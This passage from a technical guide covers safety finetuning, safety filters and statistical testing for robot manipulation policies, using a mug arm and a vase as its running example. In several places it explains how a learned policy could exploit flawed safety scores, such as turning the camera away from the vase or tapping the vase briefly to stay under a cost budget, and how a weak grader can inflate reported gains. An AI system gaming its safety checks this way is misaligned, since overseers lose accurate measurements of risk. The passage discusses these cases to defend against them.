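The prompts also raise doubts. According to the household prompt, the simulator has already detected a collision or violation, and the model has to judge how severe it is. If this prompt accompanies every image, its premise is false for the safe ones. If it is used only when the simulator detects a violation, the simulator is still labelling individual steps. The model also has to judge whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, which a single image can't show.

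A policy can also learn to exploit these scores, as it can a safety model's errors in imitation training. Suppose the mug arm's scores came from a camera on its wrist. With the vase close and in view, the answers are 0.6 for closeness, 0.6 for heading, 0.3 for contact, 0 for hidden parts and 0.3 for lack of room, which gives a severity of 7.8. If the wrist turns until the vase is out of view, the severity falls to 2 even with a perfect answer about hidden obstacles, although the arm is no further from the vase. The engineers should therefore have people label images from the *finetuned* policy, because agreement on images from the original policy wouldn't reveal this problem.

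### Preferences from existing recordings

Some teams have a policy and a set of recorded trajectories but can't collect more. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) finetunes a policy on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories, without a cost model or new rollouts. It adapts direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

A robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so the recordings contain hardly any such pairs. PREFINE creates them by sampling an action from the current policy in each recorded state. In a safe trajectory, the recorded action is the preferred one, $a^+$, and the policy's action is the rejected one, $a^-$. In an unsafe trajectory it is the other way round. The loss for each pair is

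$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_0(a^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_0(a^-|s)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is now a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. Training makes preferred actions more likely than they were originally, relative to rejected ones. A second term imitates the safe recordings. Without it, the policy's reward collapsed early in training.

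The invented pairs are often wrong. When the vase is in the path, the mug policy touches it more often than not, so the "preferred" alternative to a recorded touch would usually be another touch. Verma and colleagues measured this kind of noise on two simulated tasks. Late in the measurement period, it still affected about 62% of the pairs on one and 38% on the other.

PREFINE nevertheless met the cost limit on 11 of 12 simulated control tasks, and training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than ten for two alternatives. The average reward over the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65 on the benchmark's scale, although the paper describes the original performance as largely preserved. The preferences came from the benchmark's numerical costs rather than from people. For a VLA that works from images, the experiment by Fan and colleagues, which used pairs of real rollouts, is better evidence.

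### Constrained training inside a world model

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes finetuning a VLA without running a robot or a simulator. The policy acts inside a world model that generates video of what would happen next. One network uses the generated images to detect whether the task has succeeded, and another predicts the probability of contact at each of the next eight steps. The policy produces 16 rollouts in the world model from each starting image. Training favours the rollouts with more reward and less cost than the rest of the group, and a multiplier sets the weight given to cost.

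The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a short collision still counts in a long rollout. Four steps of certain contact give a cost of 4/16, or 0.25, whereas an average over 240 steps would give 0.02. But three steps give only 0.19, which is under the budget of 0.2, so the arm could tap the vase for three steps in every rollout. The budget also applies to the average cost over rollouts, so a group of 16 rollouts is within it if 3 contain a long collision and the others none.

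The world model and the contact predictor were trained on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each set of four tasks, and half of these trajectories included collisions. By comparison, training one of SafeVLA's policies involved 4,282 unsafe trajectories. For the physical robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no data from real collisions.

| Test | Ordinary finetuning | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
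|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacle near the object | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Simulation, obstacle further along the path | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Physical robot arm, five tasks | 10% | 36% | 70% |

The figures are safe success rates. The lead over SafeVLA disappears when obstacles are in places that training didn't cover. The physical result is striking, but it is based on ten attempts per method on each task.

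SafeDojo's multiplier also adapts less than its design suggests. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier's starting value matters a lot. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Engineers would have to tune this starting value much as they would a fixed penalty.

### When to choose these methods over imitation

The methods need very different resources:

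| Method | Where the policy practises | Safety information | Unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a safety term | nowhere, or in supervised rounds | a safety model or a known safe set | enough to train the safety model |
| SafeVLA | simulator, 15–25 million steps | an automatic cost at every step | the policy produces them |
| ShieldVLA | simulator, up to 25 million steps | one label per episode, plus a model's scores | the policy produces them |
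| PREFINE | nowhere | trajectories sorted into safe and unsafe | 20 |
| SafeDojo | world model | contact labels for every recorded step | 750 per set of tasks |

At ten actions a second, 15 million steps would take one mug arm 17 days of nonstop running, and it would break vases for much of that time. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA are therefore practical only with a simulator whose vases slide and tip like real ones.

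Imitation with a safety term is the better first choice when the recordings already contain the safe behaviour. The mug engineers have recordings of detours around the vase, so they can start with imitation. Reinforcement learning becomes worth the effort if the policy keeps failing in situations where no recording shows a route, for example when the vase blocks the usual detour.

In that case, a simulator would already report every contact, so the engineers could use ShieldVLA's gate without the vision-language model. The model's scores would be most useful on a physical robot that can't measure contact, but Tayal and Nambi have not tested their method on one. PREFINE suits a team that has sorted recordings, can't run the robot again and can accept some loss of performance. SafeDojo suits a team that can simulate collisions for the initial data and has enough hardware, since its policy training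 ran on 32 data-centre GPUs.

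## Deciding whether the safety filter stays on the robot

After finetuning, the engineers have to decide whether to run the mug arm with its safety filter. Either choice can cause problems if it differs from how the policy was trained. A policy trained with a filter may depend on it and move the arm straight toward the vase once the filter is gone. Adding a filter to a policy trained without one may make it perform badly, because each correction can move the arm into a position that no demonstration covers.

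### Policies that depend on the filter

Suppose the arm was trained by reinforcement learning with a filter that replaced every movement towards the vase with a detour. If the software recorded the movements the policy proposed, rather than the ones the arm made, training did not favour the detour.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence on their simulated drone. They varied the penalty on the size of the filter's corrections, then tested each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

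| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

A policy trained with a light penalty can hardly fly without the filter, while one trained with a penalty weight of 10 has the same average return with or without it. But the return only measures how closely the drone follows its path. Every policy broke the limits once the filter was off, though less often after training with a heavier penalty.

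Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, each with one of four kinds of filter or none, and tested each agent with the filter on and off. They conclude that training with such a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

### How a control-barrier filter corrects an action

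Many filters use a control barrier function $h$ to limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. With $h$ again as the distance to the vase minus the required 2 cm, the general form of the limit is

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the condition always holds, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

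To enforce the condition, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal $a$:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac12\lVert u-a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha h(x)\ge 0$$

Here $x$ is the robot's physical state, $f(x)$ describes how it would move without a command, $g(x)$ describes the effect of a command, and $\nabla h(x)$ is the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The quantity to minimise is quadratic in $u$ and the constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic programme. Computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond.

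If the action is simply the arm's velocity, the solution has a short formula. With $n$ as the direction pointing straight away from the vase,

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a + \max(0,\ -\alpha h - n\cdot a)\,n$$

Suppose the arm is 5 cm from the vase, so $h$ is 3 cm, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The policy proposes moving at 8 cm/s towards the vase and 2 cm/s to the left. The filter cuts the approach speed to 3 cm/s and leaves the leftward speed unchanged.

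If the policy outputs no sideways movement, the filter adds none. The margin then shrinks from 3 cm to 1.1 cm after one second and 0.15 cm after three, and the arm nearly stops in front of the vase without hitting it, so the mug never reaches the shelf. If the policy outputs some sideways movement, the arm slides around the vase, possibly through positions the teleoperator never put it in.

In their work on perfect filters, Oh and colleagues describe a related problem called chattering, in which a policy keeps proposing the same unsafe action and the filter keeps overriding it, so the robot oscillates. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested policies on a physical drone with the filter on. A policy trained without the filter reached a return of 264 out of 375, while one trained with it reached 316.

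The guarantee also assumes that the robot can do what the filter commands. *FAITH* tested barrier filters that ignored the acceleration limit of a simulated point mass. The filters kept 99.95% of runs safe with $\alpha$ at 0.5 but none with $\alpha$ at 3, because the higher value let the mass go too fast to brake in time.

### Demonstrations that prepare a policy for corrections

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the filter as it is and changes the demonstrations. Its method, InteR-VLA, uses part of a fixed budget for demonstrations that complete the task along different routes. When the filter pushes the robot off its usual path, the policy is then more likely to be able to continue the task.

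The argument compares where the robot goes in different situations. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in varied ones, and $p_S$ the distribution when the policy runs with the filter. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations is varied, the training data have the distribution $(1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu$. Measure the difference between two distributions by $d(p,q)=\int|p-q|$, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The triangle inequality gives

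$$d\big((1-\beta)p_0+\beta p_\nu,\ p_S\big) \le (1-\beta)\,d(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,d(p_\nu,p_S)$$

If the varied demonstrations are closer to filtered operation than the ordinary ones, a mixture of the two is also closer than the ordinary ones alone. For example, if the varied demonstrations are at a distance of 0.8, the ordinary ones are at 1.6, and 150 of the 200 demonstrations are varied, the mixture is at a distance of at most 1.0.

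This is a weak guarantee. Nobody knows $p_S$ when the demonstrations are recorded. The proof also keeps $p_S$ fixed, but a retrained policy proposes different actions, so the filter sends the robot to different places. Even good coverage doesn't ensure that the policy finishes the task. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

A Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket and, in a second task, close a drawer. In every test an obstacle blocked the direct path. A detector found the obstacle in the camera image, and software fitted an ellipsoid to its depth measurements and another to the end of the arm. The control-barrier filter kept the two ellipsoids apart. Each policy trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one kind:

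- ordinary demonstrations, with obstacles in the scene but not in the way
- varied routes without a blocking obstacle, such as curves to the left and right
- avoidance routes past a blocking obstacle, for example above it or to either side

These are the shares of 20 rollouts that completed the task without a collision:

| Model and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied routes, filter | Avoidance routes, filter |
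|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ put the sponge in the basket in 30% of attempts but collided in every one. With the filter, it no longer collided but almost never succeeded. The paper's headline improvement, from 0% to 90%, compares filtered policies with an unfiltered one, so the effect of the demonstrations is better measured as the difference from the second column, which is still 30 to 85 percentage points.

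Variety seems to matter more than quantity. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the sponge task safely in 60% of attempts when the demonstrations used avoidance routes, 50% when they used varied routes and 5% when they used ordinary ones. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A policy closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. When obstacles had an unfamiliar size, type or position, avoidance and varied data both beat ordinary data by at least 20 points.

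Huang and colleagues then switched the filter off for the two $\pi_{0.5}$ policies that had learned the sponge task from varied data. These are the shares of rollouts without a collision:

| Obstacles | Varied routes, no filter | Avoidance routes, no filter | Either, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 65% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 35% | 100% |

Demonstrations of how to go around an obstacle were not enough to make these policies safe. The policy trained on those demonstrations collided more often than the one trained without them, though with so few trials this may be chance. With the filter, none of the 240 rollouts with familiar obstacles in the main experiment ended in a collision, but a filter that failed once in a hundred rollouts on average would have a 9% chance of the same result.

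For the mug arm, the engineers should record detours on both sides of the vase and over the top. The policy must be able to represent several routes instead of averaging them. The engineers would also need ellipsoids for the elbow and the mug, because a filter that protects only the end of the arm would miss elbow touches, just like a safety model that fails to detect them.

### Braking along the planned path

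Another way to keep the policy in familiar territory is to slow the robot without changing its route. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, do this with a filter called PACS:

1. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and software turns them into a smooth path that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of the path and adds a full stop along the same path.
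3. It calculates every place the robot could occupy during that time, and every place a nearby person could reach given their maximum speed and the measurement error.
4. If the two don't overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed the check.

The robot starts with a verified stopping motion and replaces it only with another verified one, so it can always halt safely as long as the errors and the person's speed stay within the assumed bounds. For tasks that require contact, the filter can instead limit the robot's kinetic energy at contact.

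The policy receives images and joint angles but no speed readings, so its inputs are much the same whether the robot moves slowly or quickly. In three physical tasks (sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a hand and feeding), average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Every rollout without the filter broke a safety rule, and none with it did. On the sorting task, PACS reached 80% success, compared with 43% for a control-barrier filter that often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover. PACS was also faster to compute, taking 0.20 milliseconds per safety step compared with 0.64 for the control-barrier filter.

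In simulation, the policy's success rate averaged about 70% with or without braking, but it reached 91% with its original controller. Most of the loss therefore came from converting the policy's commands into joint paths, which happens before the filter acts. Engineers should count that loss when they compare filters.

Braking works well around people because they move away, but the mug arm would stop in front of a vase and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. The engineers could use PACS for a hand reaching across the shelf, but for the vase they would need a filter that allows detours or a policy that plans them.

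### Checking a plan and keeping a backup

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) lets the policy plan its own way around an obstacle, then checks the plan. The filter calculates the whole volume the arm would sweep through during the next actions, to check for collisions, and looks for a backup plan that could bring the arm to a safe stop afterwards. If both checks succeed, the robot carries out the policy's plan. If either fails, the robot follows the backup plan from the previous round, and the policy generates a new plan to be checked.

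RAIL had no collisions in any simulated test. In a maze with a safety rule that the demonstrations had not followed, a diffusion policy reached its goal in every run, but only 15% of the runs were safe. With RAIL, it reached the goal safely in 97% of runs. The backup planner alone did so in 58%, because it avoids walls well but can't plan far ahead.

The results were less one-sided when an arm had to pick a can out of clutter. Some policies succeeded by pushing other objects aside, which RAIL forbids. Jung and colleagues compared eight versions of each policy and measured how many percentage points of safe success the filter added or removed:

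| Policy | Actions before replanning | Worst change | Average | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 8 | +4 | +9 | +16 |
| Diffusion policy | 16 | −14 | +2 | +10 |
| ACT | 8 | −4 | +2 | +8 |
| ACT | 16 | −18 | −7 | +4 |

The filter helped more when the policy replanned often, probably because a shorter plan has fewer steps that can go wrong and the policy can react sooner after a rejection. Rejections also slow the robot down, and the diffusion policy took almost twice as many steps with RAIL as without it.

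RAIL needs the positions of all objects, which came from printed markers in the physical test, and it assumes that obstacles stay still. Checking a plan took 0.42 seconds. That is fast enough near a vase, because the arm can carry out the previous plan during the check, but it is far too slow to avoid a person's moving hand.

### Training with the filter that will stay on

If the filter is going to stay on the robot, the policy can learn to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-legged robots playing a touchdown game, in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Then they trained the playing policy with this filter on and no safety term in the reward, and kept it on for the matches.

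Wu and colleagues' robot won 76.5% of its games and stayed safe in 90%. They also added the filter to four policies that had already been trained in other ways. In the game where both robots attack, this raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68% to 46%, while its share of safe games stayed just below 70%.

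FAITH's experiments support the same conclusion. Without training through the filter, the average return on a simulated driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%.

A policy trained with a filter may learn to propose actions that the filter doesn't need to correct, or it may learn to rely on the corrections. The tournament can't show which of these Wu and colleagues' policy learned, because it didn't include a version of the policy with the filter off. Engineers who train this way should assume that the filter has to stay on the robot, as the optimality theorem by Oh and colleagues also requires. Even with the filter on, the physical robot broke a rule in 3 of 20 games against a human opponent.

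### The case for keeping the filter

A filter based on geometry can protect a new vase in a new place if it is given the vase's location and a model of how the arm moves. The unfiltered InteR-VLA policies were weakest in this situation. The engineers can also change the required clearance from 2 cm to 3 cm without retraining anything, and the same filter still works after the next round of finetuning.

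This advantage depends on knowing the geometry. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters whose safety rule is given in words. When these filters used images as input, collision rates were still between 46% and 72% on two tasks.

A safety filter can still leave many episodes unsafe even when it has perfect knowledge of the scene. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a filter an exact copy of the simulator to look ahead with. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, but in one of them it rose from 40% to only 63%, so more than a third of the episodes were still unsafe.

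The filter must also distinguish the object the robot is supposed to touch from obstacles. If it treats the mug as an obstacle, the arm can never pick it up. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output, to identify the target at every step and remove it from the list of obstacles. However, if the policy mistakes the vase for the mug, the method could remove the vase from the list and leave it unprotected.

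### The case for a policy that is safe alone

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue that a humanoid robot has little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of its own position. They therefore use a control-barrier filter only during simulated training, where positions are exact, and add a reward for actions that satisfy the barrier condition. After training, their humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

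Computing time is a weaker reason to remove the filter than it used to be. Wu and colleagues ran their policy and filter 50 times a second on a small onboard computer. FAITH replaces the search for a safe action with a single pass through a neural network, which is 18 times faster than trying 1,025 actions. Computing time is still a problem for slow filters such as RAIL, but engineers can often choose a faster one.

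Noise and sensor failure are stronger reasons to train the policy to avoid collisions itself. A filter that detects a camera failure can stop the arm, but one that fails to detect the vase, with no sign of an error, won't block motions that would hit it. If this happens in 4 of the 200 rollouts with the vase in the path (2%), a policy that always heads straight for the shelf would hit the vase all 4 times, while one that avoids collisions on its own 80% of the time would hit it about once.

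Stopping isn't always safe, though, because a humanoid that stops in mid-step falls over. When no safe action is left, FAITH's filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. In simulation, a humanoid that was pushed hard learned to fall away from the area where a person might be. A filter can therefore be useful even when it can't guarantee safety.

The safety filter doesn't cover every hazard. A filter that measures only distance to the vase can't prevent the arm from spilling coffee or gripping a thin mug too hard. It can even cause a spill by braking abruptly. The policy itself has to learn to avoid these hazards, from careful demonstrations or a safety cost.

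The mug arm meets most of the conditions for keeping the filter. It can usually stop safely, it has time to compute, and the engineers can measure the vase. They should still train the policy to need few corrections, using varied detours for imitation learning or a heavy correction penalty for reinforcement learning. Cao and Borrelli's interleaved training, which cut violations to 1% without a filter, serves the same purpose. The filter should have its own camera if possible, because a reflection that hides the vase from a shared camera will hide it from both the policy and the filter.

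## Testing whether the finetuned policy is safer

The engineers now have an original mug policy and a finetuned one, and they want to know which is less likely to hit the vase. Comparing the share of rollouts with a violation can be misleading, because a policy that rarely acts has few chances to break a rule. If finetuning makes the arm reach the mug more often, the violation rate can rise even if the arm handles objects more carefully.

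### Engagement and risk

*MANIGUARD* measures how often a policy acts and how risky it is when it does. Its 200 simulated household tasks for a Franka arm fall into six families: clutter, cabinets, stacks, jars, lids and dusty containers. Automatic monitors check every step against temporal-logic rules, such as keeping a jar on the table until its lid is shut. The researchers finetuned four VLAs on 8,000 simulated demonstrations, 40 per task, all of which completed the task without breaking a rule. The study covers more than 23,000 rollouts, including tests of the original models.

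A rollout counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters for the task, and the monitors count violations only from then on. The violation rate is therefore a product:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged})$$

Three of the models could also run without finetuning, and they looked 78 to 83% safe. But they completed less than 2% of their tasks, and in half to four fifths of their "safe" rollouts the arm never touched a relevant object. This is how finetuning changed them:

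| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged rollouts | Violations among all rollouts | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22.3% → 17.5% | 0.3% → 29.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 16.7% → 23.8% | 0.2% → 27.0% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 16.8% → 37.3% | 0% → 7.5% |

With $\pi_{0.5}$, the arm engaged twice as often after finetuning, but the violation rate among engaged rollouts fell by more than half, so total violations fell. That rate also fell for $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA, but not by enough to offset the extra engagement.

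The engineers need both rates because the total predicts how many things will break if they install the policy, while the conditional rate shows how risky the policy is once it acts. The total can fall while the policy becomes more dangerous when it acts. When the researchers moved the objects in the jar tasks, the finetuned $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged in only 40 of 78 rollouts, down from 77 before the move. Its total violation rate fell from 38% to 35%, but its conditional rate rose from 39% to 67%.

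The conditional rate can also be misleading, because finetuned policies engage in tasks that the original policies hardly ever started. The rates before and after finetuning therefore cover different mixes of tasks, and it helps to compare them within each task family. For $\pi_0$, the conditional rate fell in four families and stayed at zero in the clutter tasks, but it rose from 27% to 41% in the tasks with dusty containers, where the arm must never touch or drop the food.

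Averaging over all tasks also obscures how often successes were unsafe outside the clutter tasks. Overall, 6 to 21% of a finetuned policy's successes broke a rule, depending on the policy. But most successes came from the clutter tasks, where no policy broke a rule in the main simulated tests. In the other five task families, the share of unsafe successes was 20% for $\pi_{0.5}$, 52% for $\pi_0$, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA.

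The mug engineers should therefore report results separately for rollouts with the vase in the path. They also need a broader definition of engagement, because an arm can pass 1 cm from the vase before touching anything. They could count a rollout as engaged once the arm touches the mug or comes within 2 cm of the vase.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines task completion and safety into a single number. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't improve its number by doing nothing. One simulated policy reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but failed the test because it exceeded the budget in 10.6% of them. The combined number works well as a pass mark, but a mug left on the table counts the same as a broken vase, so the engineers should also count unfinished tasks and exceeded budgets separately.

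### More demonstrations, new scenes and a physical robot

More demonstrations helped only in some tasks. *MANIGUARD* finetuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. In the clutter tasks, safe success rose from 64% with 8 demonstrations to 80% with 40. In the cabinet tasks, 8 demonstrations lowered the conditional violation rate from 73% to 35%. With 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations, the rate was 32%, 42% and 30%, and safe success never exceeded 4%. *MANIGUARD* suggests that these tasks need different data, such as recoveries and states close to failure.

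Stating the safety rule in plain words in the instruction, during both training and testing, also had mixed results. In the jar tasks, the share of engaged rollouts that stayed safe rose by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies tested. In the stacking tasks, it fell by 7 to 8 points for two of the three.

Each of the 200 tasks also has four altered versions, with a recoloured target, a reworded instruction, moved objects or a different room, all under the same safety rules. The finetuned $\pi_{0.5}$'s safe success fell from 30% to between 22% and 27%, depending on the change. Rewording the instruction cut SmolVLA's safe success from 7.5% to 0.5%. Moving the objects, the most relevant change for an arm that has to avoid a vase, raised $\pi_0$'s conditional violation rate in the cabinet tasks from 31% to 54%.

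Simulation was a poor predictor of violations on the physical robot. The researchers recreated one clutter scene and a shortened cabinet task on a real Franka arm and ran three finetuned policies 30 times in each condition. When the researchers recoloured the target or moved the objects in the clutter scene, none of the policies broke a rule in simulation. On the real arm, the policies broke a rule in 17, 20 and 16 of 30 rollouts. Across all 12 comparisons, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates and 0.09 for violation rates.

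Differences in grading may explain part of this gap. An operator judged the physical rollouts by eye, whereas in simulation the clutter rule is violated only when an object falls to the floor or tilts by more than 45°. The physical scenes were also approximate copies of the simulated ones. Even so, a violation rate of zero in simulation is no reason to expect zero on the robot.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few physical trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run $n$ scenes both ways and add the average difference to the result of $N$ further simulations:

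$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

Here $Y_i$ is the physical result in scene $i$, and $f$ is the simulated result. Suppose the mug arm touches the vase in 2% of 3,000 simulated rollouts. In 100 scenes that the engineers run both ways, it touches the vase 6 times in reality and 3 times in simulation. The correction is 3 percentage points, so the estimated real-world rate is 5%.

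Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer physical trials with the method when they measured overall policy performance. The method saves no trials if the simulator can't predict the real outcome. In the altered clutter scenes, the simulated violation rate was always zero, so the estimate would depend entirely on the physical trials.

### How many trials are enough

According to Badithela and colleagues, most studies report success rates from a small number of physical trials, for example 20 to 40. That can show a large gain in success, but it says little about rare accidents. If a policy breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through $N$ trials without a violation with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

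$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/N}$$

For 20 trials, $p_{\max}$ is 13.9%, so an arm that hits the vase about one time in seven could still produce 20 clean trials. The 95% means that a policy with a rate above $p_{\max}$ would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance this policy's rate is below $p_{\max}$.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed to support a chosen limit, which is roughly 3 divided by that limit. A single violation makes the test much longer:

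| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

GS and colleagues use the same calculation, the Clopper-Pearson bound, at 90% confidence. To support a 5% limit on the failure rate, they need 45 trials with no failures, or 306 trials with ten failures.

The trials have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks run without resets, warns that each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials understates the uncertainty. The mug engineers should reset the scene and draw a new arrangement before each trial, since repeating one arrangement 299 times would test only that arrangement.

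The trials also need to include the hazard. If the vase stands in the path in one placement out of five, only about 60 of 299 ordinary placements are relevant. Sixty clean trials support a limit of 4.9% rather than 1%.

The engineers should fix the number of trials in advance. An arm that hits the vase in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a contact. If the engineers restart the count after every contact and allow ten attempts, the chance of at least one run of 299 without a contact rises to 40%. Sequential tests are designed for checking the data repeatedly as trials are run. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one for comparing robot policies, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies.

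Comparing two fairly safe policies takes even more trials. The engineers would need about 2,300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 2% to 1%. They would need about 20 of each to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 63% to 20%.

### Why the grader has to be independent

These calculations assume that someone can recognise a violation. The engineers' safety model could grade thousands of rollouts quickly, but it also selected the training data. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They warn that a single error in a model used to judge behaviour can affect the training data, the ranking of policies, the reward and the actions the robot may execute, and that in each case the error looks like a correct result.

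If the safety model never detects elbow touches, as in the earlier case, it can exaggerate how much finetuning helped. Say that in 200 tests with the vase in the path, the original policy touches the vase 90 times with the mug and 10 times with the elbow, and the finetuned policy touches it 60 times, always with the elbow. The safety model counts a drop from 90 touches to 0, when the actual drop is from 100 to 60. Running more trials wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the safety model would miss the elbow touches in those too.

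Wan and colleagues propose grading the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the safety model used in training and once with a panel of graders not used in training. They divide the improvement measured by the panel by the improvement measured by the safety model to find how much of the gain is real. In the mug example, the share of safe rollouts rises by 45 percentage points according to the safety model and by 20 according to an accurate panel, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the panel confirmed the whole gain, and a negative ratio would mean that it found the policy had become less safe.

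The panel could be a contact sensor on the vase and two people who watch recordings from a separate camera without knowing which policy they are seeing. People miss things too, so the engineers should measure how often the two people disagree, and count missed touches separately from false alarms. If the panel misses half of all touches at random, 299 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the rate of touches, instead of 1%. The trials support no limit for any kind of touch that the panel always misses.

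Finetuning can also invalidate a safety model's calibration. If engineers set its threshold by conformal prediction on rollouts from the original policy, the guarantee doesn't apply to the finetuned policy, which produces different rollouts. They would need to label new rollouts and reset the threshold. Wan and colleagues point out that the correction from paired physical and simulated trials would need the same update.

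The direct evidence for this concern comes from language models. Wan and colleagues report that training them against a weak grader produces gains that an independent panel doesn't confirm, and that the gap between the grader's and the panel's assessments widens as training continues. They found no corresponding measurement for robots.

*MANIGUARD* has a milder version of the problem, because the same monitors filtered the demonstrations and graded the simulated rollouts. The monitors apply fixed rules to exact positions, so a policy can't exploit the errors of a learned model. But if the rules leave out a hazard, neither the filtering nor the grading will catch it. Only the physical trials had a different grader, and they were also where violations appeared in the clutter scene.

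### A test sequence for the mug arm

Several recent papers test policies in stages. *DexDICE* (2026) tested each method for a mobile robot 250 times in a simulator calibrated to the real machine before running 10 physical trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a grasping policy to meet five limits at once, including at least 92% success, no collisions and drops in at most 3% of attempts. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) sets tighter limits for physical robots than for simulation, and the tightest for spaces shared with people, where riskier updates need human approval.

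The mug engineers could use four stages. In every trial that counts, the vase stands in the path and the arrangement is new.

| Stage | Set-up | Requirement | Stop the stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulation | 3,000 scenes not used in training, both policies, filter off | lower conditional violation rate than the original policy, and at least equal safe success | either comparison fails, or a person finds a new kind of contact |
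| Filtered trials | physical arm at low speed, filter on, unbreakable dummy vase, nobody within reach | 473 trials with at most one contact | the arm makes a second contact |
| Supervised trials | normal speed, filter on, glass vase, a person at the stop button | 299 trials with no contact and no takeover near the vase | either one happens |
| Wider use | a few arms at first, filter on, previous policy ready to restore | 2,995 checked placements with no contact | any arm touches a vase |

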